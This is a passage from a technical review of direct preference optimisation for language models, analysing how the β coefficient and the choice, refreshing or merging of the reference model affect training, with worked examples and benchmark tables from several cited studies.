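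The large shifts in token log-probabilities that come with a small β help explain the risk. Most tokens became slightly less probable, while a few changed enormously. Among common tokens, the end-of-answer token's log-probability fell most, and it fell further when β was smaller, which made answers longer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence, so that its answers average ten sentences. Lowering the log-probability of stopping by 0.7 halves that chance and doubles the average length. A change of −10, which Liu and colleagues give as their example of an extreme shift, makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. The KL penalty applies to whole answers and does little to prevent such a change in a single token.

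A larger study suggests that no single β works well in every setting. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of β and learning rate. For the 4B model, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. The worst combinations made the model worse than it was before DPO. On one dataset, β = 0.01 gave the best overall score at every model size, though it was also the smallest value tried. But when they switched to UltraFeedback, the combination that had been best for the 8B and 14B models came last of the nine they compared. They ran each combination with only one random seed, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

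Mahadik and colleagues also found that validation loss is a poor guide for choosing between runs. On average, the run with the lowest loss scored about halfway between the best and worst runs, and for the smallest model it scored worst on chat benchmarks. They compared finished runs, not checkpoints within a run, but their result still casts some doubt on how Liu and colleagues chose their checkpoints.

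Two applied projects also differ on how much β matters. *PrivSTRUCT* (2026) used DPO to train a Llama model to find the headings in privacy policies. At β = 0.1 the model failed to identify meaningful headings, and 0.4 worked best of the five values tried. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), on detecting polarising text, tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.5 and got nearly the same classification score each time, between 0.8065 and 0.8142. The paper concludes that the quality of the pairs mattered more than β. It also says that every run beat the starting model, but that model scored 0.8097, higher than the lowest run.

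### Removing the reference

Liu and colleagues also came close to a controlled test of the reference by setting every reference margin in the DPO loss to zero. They show that this corresponds to maximising the average reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to e^(r/β), with no reference factor. In effect, the reference assigns equal probability to every string, including gibberish.

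A third version keeps a reference but leaves out the prompt when computing the reference probability. It divides the policy's probability for an answer by the fine-tuned model's probability for the same answer without any prompt. By Bayes' theorem, that ratio measures how much the answer raises the probability of the prompt. The table shows the best result for each version, with Mistral 7B as the starting model.

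| Loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 7.57 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 |

Without a reference, the answers were worse than DPO's and about twice as long. The reference computed without the prompt kept length under control but did not match DPO's score. On this evidence, an answer's probability without the prompt is enough to limit length, but the rest of the reference's benefit depends on including the prompt.

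The best β for the loss without a reference is very large. Liu and colleagues think a large β helps because higher entropy prevents degeneration. The gradient weight suggests another reason. With no reference and β = 100, the weight is already below 0.007 at a policy margin of 0.05. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly therefore get almost no weight, which limits how far training can widen the margin on any pair.

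DPO's lead also depends on how β is tuned, and would have been 1.2 points instead of 3.4 at β = 0.1. Similarly, ORPO, which needs no reference, had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, ahead of the published Zephyr model trained with DPO at β = 0.1 (13.42) but behind DPO at β = 0.01. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, so it is good evidence that the reference can help but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

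### Borrowing a stronger reference

The DPO loss doesn't require the reference to be a copy of the starting policy. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. In another run, they used a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Reference | Reference's own score | Best score after DPO | Best β |
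|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Its own starting copy | 7.57 | 16.25 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B after DPO | 16.24 | 16.75 | 1 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Its own starting copy | 8.50 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 11.17 | 1 |

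With a borrowed reference, the relative margin no longer starts at zero, and it is negative wherever the reference favours the chosen answer more strongly than the policy does. With β = 1, such a pair has a weight near 1 until the policy's margin approaches the reference's, and a weight below 0.01 once it exceeds the reference's by 5. The policy therefore tends to copy the reference's margins, at least where they are larger than its own. This explains why a larger β worked best with most of the borrowed references.

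Using another model as the reference helps only if that model suits the policy. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 ended up worse than before training even at the best β, and it degenerated when β was 0.1 or lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need a similar architecture or similar pretraining. Mistral 7B and the reference that improved it share a base model, and Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. But using Llama 3 instead of a copy of Tulu 2 as the reference improved Tulu 2's result by only 0.7 points, and four pairings are too few to establish a rule. The models don't need a shared vocabulary, since the Llama 3 reference helped Tulu 2 even though the two split text into tokens differently.

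### Whether the reference sets a ceiling

Liu and colleagues say that the reference may impose an upper limit on what DPO can achieve, and a policy that reaches 20.25 with a reference at 20.55 seems to fit. The derivation of DPO implies nearly the opposite. The reference is itself one of the policies that the KL-penalised objective compares, and it pays no penalty, so the optimal policy π\* must do at least as well:

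$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$$

In theory, the optimal policy's average reward is therefore never lower than the reference policy's, and β limits how much higher it can be.

Real training guarantees neither. With their own copies as references, both policies finished well above the reference, and Mistral 7B more than doubled its score. With Llama 3 70B as the reference, both finished at less than half of its score, so something else limited them, perhaps the size of the models or the limited number of pairs. With the DPO-trained reference, the policy finished above the reference at only one of five values of β, and by half a point. The near tie at 20 may reflect a policy copying the margins of a model with the same base. These results can all be explained without a ceiling.

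### Changing β while the reference stays fixed

If the right β depends on the data, one value may not suit every pair in a dataset. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's dialogue pairs with an easier version in which a small fine-tuned model had written the rejected answers. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a Pythia 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a larger β helped on the easier ones.

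Their method adjusts β for each batch of training pairs:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here M̄ is the batch's average relative margin multiplied by β₀, M₀ is a running average of M̄ over earlier batches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch with M̄ = 1.5 and M₀ = 1.0 gets a β of 0.125. The method also drops 20% of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are unusually far above or below the average. GPT-4 judged the resulting models' answers against the ones people had preferred.

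| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| DPO with changing β | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| β-DPO (changing β and filtering) | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

For the two smaller models, changing β on its own adds at most a point, and most of the gain appears only with filtering. When 40% of the pairs came from the easier set, plain DPO had a win rate of 29.2%. Setting β by batch raised it to 34.9%, but setting β separately for each pair lowered it to 16.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers. Their formula does give extreme values of β for pairs with unusual margins, and can make β negative unless the program sets a minimum.

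*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless sets β separately for each pair and reports better results. Its method, ε-DPO, moves the model's raw token scores (logits) slightly further from the reference's, or closer to them, to estimate what the policy margin would be if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. If the margin grows with distance from the reference, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If the margin shrinks, the pair gets β/(1 − ε). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these values are 0.099 and 0.101. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

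For small ε, the test has a simple form. The method lowers β when

$$m - m_{\mathrm{ref}} \;>\; K_w - K_l$$

where K_w is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, added up along the chosen answer, and K_l is the same sum for the rejected one. If the two sums are equal, every pair with a positive relative margin gets a smaller β. This fits the finding of Lee and colleagues that their rule usually does the reverse of β-DPO, giving the larger β to pairs with small margins.

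β-DPO and ε-DPO therefore treat hard pairs differently. Each pair's gradient is weighted by βσ(−βΔ), where Δ is the pair's relative margin. Raising β increases this weight when βΔ is below about 1.28 and decreases it when βΔ is above that. For a barely learned pair, β-DPO tends to lower β, which reduces the weight, while ε-DPO increases the weight.

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO scored 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. With Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 35.6% against DPO's 26.8%, but led by only 17.2% to 16.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the size of the gains depends on which baseline they used. Wu and colleagues, who also followed SimPO's set-up, report only 21.0% for DPO on Mistral, compared with the 26.8% above. That difference of almost 6 points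 is more than twice β-DPO's gain on that model.

ε-DPO also gives up part of the convenience of a frozen reference. It needs the reference's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so storing these in advance takes far more space than one number per pair.

### Training a better reference first

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps β fixed within each run but replaces the reference. It first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses that model as the frozen reference for a second run, which starts again from the original model and uses the same pairs.

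They treat the reference as a way to weight examples. Suppose the first run raised the margin of the pair with a reference margin of −30 to −10. In the second run, with β = 0.1, the pair starts with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5. When the policy's margin reaches −10, the weight is 0.5, compared with 0.12 in ordinary DPO. If the first run didn't raise a pair's margin, that pair starts with a weight of 0.5 or less. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that proved learnable in the first, which may also reduce the influence of wrong labels.

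| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The second model beat its own reference in all eight cases on that benchmark and in seven of eight on Arena-Hard, which is further evidence against a ceiling. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because two epochs of ordinary DPO gave 11.0% and 35.2% on the two Llama models, less than Pre-DPO's 12.5% and 39.3%.

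The evidence that reweighting is the cause is weaker. Pan and colleagues point out that the pairs have higher weights at the end of Pre-DPO than at the end of DPO, but a reference with larger margins raises the weight at any given policy margin, whether or not the higher weight helps. They also split UltraFeedback in two and trained a reference on each half. When they trained the policy on the first half, the reference trained on that half raised the score from 11.6% to 13.9%, and the reference trained on the other half raised it to 12.9%. When they trained the policy on the second half, the score was 14.1% with the reference from the same half, 13.8% with the reference from the other half, and 13.9% with plain DPO, so neither reference made a real difference.

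Liu and colleagues followed almost the same procedure when they used a DPO-trained reference, but gained only half a point. Both groups found that the best β is higher with a trained reference, and in one case Pan and colleagues saw it rise from 0.005 to 0.2. This is expected if the policy mainly has to match margins that the reference already has.

### What open models do now

Open recipes from 2025 and 2026 still freeze the reference. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes the standard set-up in the widely used training libraries LLaMA-Factory and TRL, in which the reference is a frozen copy of the policy at the start of DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the loss but keeps the frozen copy and sets β to 0.05.

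The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its full recipes, has changed its β more than its reference. Its first *OLMo* (2024) used β = 0.1, while *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) used 5. Olmo 3 still measures the policy against the initial model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the basis for Olmo 3's preference data, tried 5 and 10. Other researchers have copied β = 5. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes it from Olmo 3, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses it when running Ai2's recipe for OLMo 2.

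The newer recipes divide each answer's log-probability by its length, so a β of 5 does not restrain the policy fifty times more strongly than a β of 0.1 in standard DPO. For two answers of 500 tokens, a β of 5 on the averages equals 0.01 on the sums, the value that worked best for Mistral 7B. For reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, it equals 0.0005. If both answers in the pair with a reference margin of −30 have 300 tokens, the weight at a policy margin of −10 is 0.42, compared with 0.12 under DPO with β = 0.1. Ai2's recipe therefore gives pessimistic pairs substantial weight for much longer, without changing the reference.

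Olmo 3's reasoning models made substantial gains from DPO with a frozen reference, even though models from another family wrote every answer in the preference data. DPO came between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7B model's score from 57.6% to 62.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8% to 75.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score on MATH fell from 94.4% to 92.4%. The developers trained for one epoch, tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs, and found that stopping early was important.

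## The view that the reference should follow the policy

Pre-DPO replaces the reference once, before the final run. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) update it throughout training. They see no harm in the policy moving far from the supervised fine-tuned model if its answers improve, and they suspect that DPO deteriorates far from the reference because the reference is fixed. Their method is called Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), after optimisation methods that search a limited region around the current point and then move the region to the new point.

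### Soft and hard updates

A soft update blends the policy into the reference after every training step. Writing θ for the policy's parameters and θ_ref for the reference's,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO. Averaging two networks' parameters often produces nonsense, but it can work here because both networks started from the same weights.

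A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and keeps the reference fixed in between. (This τ is a number of steps and is unrelated to the coefficient in IPO.) Under both schemes the gradient has the same form as before, except that the reference margin m_ref now changes during the run.

The reference has to stay in memory, because computing its log-probabilities once at the start is no longer enough. Compared with DPO, training took about 3% longer with hard updates and 4% longer with soft ones.

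### What a refresh does to one pair

The pair with a reference margin of −30 and a policy margin of −10 has seen its weight fall to 0.119 at β = 0.1, although the policy still prefers the rejected answer. A hard update changes the reference margin to −10. The relative margin drops to zero, the weight returns to 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69 without any change in the policy. The policy margin then has to rise 20 units, to +10, before the weight falls to 0.119 again, and the policy starts to prefer the chosen answer during that rise. In the one-pair equation of Xu and colleagues, the policy margin takes 272 units of time to go from −10 to zero after the update, compared with 1,370 under the original reference.

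Refreshing the reference suits that case best. The same update also affects a pair that the policy learned long ago, with a reference margin of 30 and a policy margin of 50. That pair's weight returns to 0.5 too, and training starts pushing its policy margin towards 70.

Refreshing the reference also means that IPO's finite target, which distinguishes it from DPO, limits the margin only within each round and not over the whole run. With a coefficient of 0.1, IPO stops at a relative margin of 5, so the target for the policy margin on the pessimistic pair is −25. If the reference moves to the policy each time the policy reaches the target, the target rises by 5 per round. The policy margin reaches zero in the sixth round and becomes positive in the seventh.

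### N rounds amount to one round with β/N

Suppose that training solves each round exactly, and that the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* applies the formula for the optimal policy repeatedly. With a reward r_t in round t and a starting model π₀,

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_N \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big)$$

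The paper uses this to show that the rewards of successive stages add up. If the reward is the same every time, the sum is Nr, and

$$\pi_N \propto \pi_0\, e^{Nr/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{r/(\beta/N)}$$

This is the policy that a single round with coefficient β/N would have produced from the original reference.

In the running example, if 88.1% of people prefer the chosen answer, the reward lead is 2 and each round at β = 0.1 adds 20 to the margin. Three rounds take the margin from −30 to −10, then to 10, then to 30. A single round with β = 0.033 also takes it from −30 to 30. If the reference instead gives the better of two answers a probability of 1%, and the reward lead is 1, one round with β = 1 raises that probability to 2.7% and ten rounds raise it to 99.6%.

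The original reference therefore stays in the formula, but its influence shrinks with every round. Disagreement among labellers also restrains the policy less each round. If 12% of them prefer the rejected answer, the margin stops 20 units above the reference, but the reference then moves up 20 units too. After enough rounds, nearly all the probability is on the answer with the highest reward, as it would be with no KL penalty.

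If a moving reference does better than a well-chosen small β, the cause must be something that the assumption of exact solutions ignores. Real rounds are short, their data may differ, and refreshing the reference changes which pairs affect training most. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that lowering β did not match TR-DPO, which gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

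### What restrains a policy whose reference keeps up

Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly used α = 0.6 for soft updates in their Pythia models. After each step, 60% of the reference then comes from the current policy, 24% from the policy one step earlier, 9.6% from the step before that, and so on. Its average age is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.67 \text{ steps}$$

If a pair's margin grows by 100 over a run of 1,000 steps, such a reference trails the policy by less than 0.07 in margin. At β = 0.1, the weight then stays at 0.498 for the whole run.

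With a constant weight of one half, training pushes up every pair's margin m equally hard, whether or not the policy has already learned the pair. The loss behaves like −(β/2)m, which has no minimum, so β scales the gradient but doesn't set a stopping point. Disagreement among the labels doesn't set one either. If 11.9% of the labels on a pair are flipped, the net push is β(0.5 − 0.119), which stays positive however large the margin becomes. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they trained without the weight.

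That leaves the length of the run and the size of its steps. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch with a low, decaying learning rate and capped the size of the gradient. They still saw signs that this was not always enough. Training and generation became unstable with α = 0.9 or with hard updates more often than every 16 steps, and they left those runs out of their tables. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, a model began repeating words.

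### The argument from vanishing curvature

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the benefit of refreshing through the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. With s = −β(m − m_ref), the matrix of second derivatives for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L} = \sigma(s)\,\nabla_\theta^2 s + \sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^{\top}$$

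As the relative margin grows, σ(s) goes to zero, and so do both terms. With β = 0.1, for example, the factor σ(s)σ(−s) falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.105 at a relative margin of 20. Their hypothesis starts from the common observation that chosen and rejected answers both lose probability during DPO. If this happens early in training, they argue, the flattening loss makes it hard to reverse, and probability keeps moving to answers outside the dataset. Resetting the reference restores the curvature and might stop this shift.

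The weakness of this argument is that a refresh changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. If a step with a weight of 0.12 lowers the probability of both answers, a step from the same point with a weight of 0.5 lowers them more. With many pairs, a refresh also changes their relative weights and so the overall direction, but the curvature argument doesn't imply that the new direction is better. IPO also fits the argument poorly. Part of its curvature doesn't shrink as training proceeds, as the paper acknowledges, yet IPO gained more than DPO from a moving reference in the largest experiment.

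To illustrate the hypothesis, they reused the toy problem of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, which has nine possible sequences of actions. They first trained the network on three of the sequences with supervised learning, then trained it for 200 epochs on a single preference pair. On average over 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO again moved probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With soft updates to the reference (α = 0.6) or a refresh of it every 8 steps, those seven sequences lost probability and the chosen one gained it.

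With only one pair, however, the reference can affect little besides the speed of training. If the steps are small, DPO and TR-DPO follow the same path through parameter space, apart from effects of the optimiser, and TR-DPO gets further along it in 200 epochs. So the result may simply mean that the uncompared sequences gain probability at first and lose it later. Running ordinary DPO for longer would have tested this.

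### Results with Llama 3

Two 8B models had the largest gains. The base model went through supervised fine-tuning before it was trained on UltraFeedback. The Instruct model generated eight answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst. Soft updates used α = 0.8, and hard updates used τ = 32. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates.

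| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5% | 3.2% | 24.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 17.8% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5% | 19.4% | 43.6% | 33.8% |
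| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1% | 21.1% | 42.6% | 34.5% |

Hard updates improved the base model's score by 9.5 points, far more than the sampling error of about 0.8. The Instruct model gained only 2.5 points, and nothing on Arena-Hard. This may be because the Instruct model wrote the answers in its own training pairs, whereas UltraFeedback's answers came from other models. Using a model's own answers removes the most extreme reference margins before training starts.

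The comparison favours TR-DPO in two ways. Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the set-up of the paper that introduced SimPO and reused its DPO and IPO scores instead of retraining those baselines. They also tried eight values of α and five of τ on AlpacaEval 2, and the table uses the values that gave TR-DPO and TR-IPO their best scores there. Still, all five refresh intervals beat DPO, including τ = 256, which scored 20.3% with only one refresh in a run of about 480 steps.

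The soft updates are harder to interpret. With α = 0.1, the reference trails the policy by 9 steps on average, close to the 7.5 steps with a refresh every 16 steps (τ = 16). Both should keep the weight close to 0.5, but the base model scored 17.2% with α = 0.1, slightly below DPO, and 26.4% with τ = 16. Raising α to 0.8 shortens the lag to a quarter of a step, which should hardly change the weight, but the score rose by 10 points. Either the soft updates in these runs were weaker than the formula implies, or something besides the average lag matters.

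The gains in chat did not carry over to tests of knowledge and reasoning. On MixEval, a collection of such tests, the base model averaged 71.2% with DPO and 71.1% to 71.3% with TR-DPO. On MixEval's school mathematics questions from GSM8K, it scored 78.0% with DPO, 74.2% with soft updates and 72.0% with hard updates. The Instruct model scored 65.2% on the MATH questions with DPO but 51.6% with hard updates, less than the 61.0% it scored before preference training. Some of the subsets are small, so single scores are unreliable.

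### Results with Pythia

The results are more mixed for the older Pythia models, which were trained on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's answers with DPO's on 500 prompts per setting, at β = 0.05, α = 0.6 and τ = 512. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons TR-DPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Model | Dialogue, soft | Dialogue, hard | Summaries, soft | Summaries, hard |
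|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

TR-DPO lost in four of the twelve settings, which were both soft-update runs at 6.9B and both summarisation runs at 12B. With 500 comparisons, a lead has a standard error of about 4 points, so only the leads of 10.0 and 8.4 can be distinguished from chance, and the deficit of 7.8 nearly can. A second table in the paper gives 41.8 to 34.2 for the 2.8B model's dialogues with hard updates, instead of 39.8 to 36.8, which shows how much the result for one setting can vary.

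The stated training settings make the 8.4-point lead at 6.9B, one of the paper's headline results, hard to explain. With 73,396 summary pairs and batches of 128, one epoch lasts about 573 steps. A reference refreshed every 512 steps therefore changes only once, 61 steps before the end, when linear decay has cut the learning rate to about an eighth of its peak. Those final steps account for little more than 1% of the learning rate summed over the run, so TR-DPO and DPO should have produced almost the same model. IPO's lead of 14.3 points in the same setting is even harder to explain, and it is unlikely to be chance because it exceeds three standard errors. Perhaps the runs differed in some other respect.

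On dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, updating the reference every 64 steps lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%, updating every 128 steps tied, and longer intervals won. With the Llama 3 base model, 64 steps was the third-best of the five intervals and beat DPO by 6 points. Users of the method must therefore tune the update rate as well as β, and a bad choice can give worse results than keeping the reference fixed.

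### Resets between stages or after many steps

A gentler scheme resets the reference only when the training data change. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* sorts its data into 5,000 easy, 9,000 medium and 7,000 hard pairs, trains for one epoch on each set in turn, and uses each stage's final policy as the reference for the next. A hard pair therefore starts with a relative margin of zero, even if training on the easier pairs changed the probabilities of its two responses.

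An ablation with LLaVA 1.6 7B, a model that answers questions about images, separates the resets from the sorting.

| Sorted by difficulty | Reference reset | Descriptions with invented objects | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7.0% | 32.3% |
| Yes | No | 9.7% | 37.5% |
| No | Yes | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| No | No | 9.0% | 41.7% |

Resetting helped when the data were sorted and made little difference when they were not. This makes sense if a fixed reference is a problem mainly for late pairs that differ from the early ones. But with sorted data, the benefit of resetting was about 8 descriptions on the first benchmark, which has 300 instances, and about 5 answers on the second, which has 96 questions.

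Xu and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the reference while training an 8B reasoning model on its own solutions to mathematics problems. The best accuracy was 50% with a frozen reference, 68% with a refresh every 2,000 steps, 71% at both 1,000 and 500, and 73% at 200. SimPO, which uses no reference, reached 75%. They conclude that refreshing recovers most of the accuracy lost with a stale reference.

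The accuracy here seems to be the paper's usual measure, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. A refresh should raise it by letting the policy move further and overturn more of the reference's wrong rankings, as a smaller β did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with a frozen reference. Xu and colleagues do not include a run with a smaller β, so their experiment can't separate this effect from any other benefit of refreshing the reference. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the model solves more problems.

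### A reference between the old model and the new

Xu and colleagues also derive a compromise between freezing the reference and letting it follow. They look for the reference that minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences to the current policy and to the initial model π₀. The solution is a geometric average,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

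where α is the share of the weight on the current policy. Unlike a soft update, this always blends the policy with the initial model and never with the previous reference, so the starting point keeps its influence throughout.

For DPO the result turns out to be familiar. If m₀ is the initial model's margin on a pair, the new reference margin is (1 − α)m₀ + αm, and the relative margin becomes

$$m - m_{\mathrm{ref}} = (1-\alpha)(m - m_0)$$

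The weight is then σ(−β(1 − α)(m − m₀)), the same as in ordinary DPO with the initial model as the reference and β(1 − α) as the coefficient. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the pair that has moved from −30 to −10 has a reference margin of −18 and a weight of 0.31, the same as under a frozen reference with β = 0.04. If 11.9% of its labels are flipped, the margin still stops rising 50 units above the initial model's. So the interpolated reference keeps a finite restraint on the margin, but apart from the size of the steps, a smaller β would do the same with less computation.

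Xu and colleagues call this reference optimal. It is optimal by the criterion they chose, but that doesn't show whether it leads to good answers. They also liken the case α = 1 to SimPO, but with α = 1 the reference equals the policy and the weight stays at 0.5, whereas SimPO's weight falls as the margin grows.

### When errors enter the reference

Unlike a frozen reference, a moving one can pick up mistakes from the preference data. This is Fu and Xue's (2026) main objection to iterative DPO in *TPMM-DPO*. If wrong labels distort the policy in one round, the next round starts from the distorted policy and measures all progress against it. Fu and Xue add that each new reference changes the loss, so the objective is no longer stationary and training may oscillate.

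They tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness data over three rounds at β = 0.1. After each round the policy wrote new answers, a 13B reward model labelled them, and they flipped a set share of the labels at random. With 10% flipped, the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model rose from 56.8% to 61.5% and then fell to 59.7%. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which the training had not covered, it rose from 54.2% to 57.4% and then fell to 51.1%.

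Their remedy, TPMM-DPO, builds each new reference from all the policies so far. It averages their parameters θ⁽ᵗ⁾ with weights a_t that are positive and sum to 1:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} a_t\, \theta^{(t)}$$

A short training run sets the weights while the policies stay frozen, so that the merged model favors chosen answers over rejected ones by a larger margin. A bonus for spreading the weights evenly keeps them from concentrating on a single policy. The table compares the win rates of TPMM-DPO and ordinary iterative DPO, which uses the latest policy as its reference. The first round is identical for both.

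| Flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2, latest policy | Round 3, latest policy | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

When most labels are wrong, a model that learns from them correctly will get worse every round, with any reference. The decline at 70%, which Fu and Xue cite as a sign of accumulating noise, would therefore be expected even if noise did not accumulate. At 50% the labels contain no information. The rows at 10% and 30% are relevant because most labels there are right and the third round still undoes part of the second round's gain. Each of those falls is only about 2 points on a test of 1,000 prompts, so the 6-point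 fall on UltraFeedback is stronger evidence.

The reference may not have caused the decline, since the answers and labels also changed in every round. No run kept the original reference while the policy generated new answers, which would have shown whether the third round failed because of changes to the reference or because of the pairs used for training.

The merged reference helped, but protection from noise can explain only part of the gain. In the third round it added 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped and 6.9 points with none. A simpler explanation is that merging moves the reference partway back towards the starting model, restoring some of the restraint that a full refresh removes. A plain average of the past policies also prevented the third-round fall, reaching a win rate of 63.7% with 10% of labels flipped. To deal with noise alone, changing the loss may be enough. Robust DPO,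 which corrects for the expected share of flipped labels, scored 65.9%, above every version of iterative DPO except the one with learned weights. Fu and Xue also chose the strength of the evenness bonus by comparing these same win rates, which ranged from 63.0% without the bonus to 68.4% at the best of six settings. The advantage of learned weights over a plain average may therefore be smaller on new data.

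## The view that the reference should be dropped, or ignored where it is wrong

After training, the policy generates answers without the reference, so some researchers argue that training should raise the policy's own margin between preferred and rejected answers and leave the reference out of the loss. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that the policy still gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

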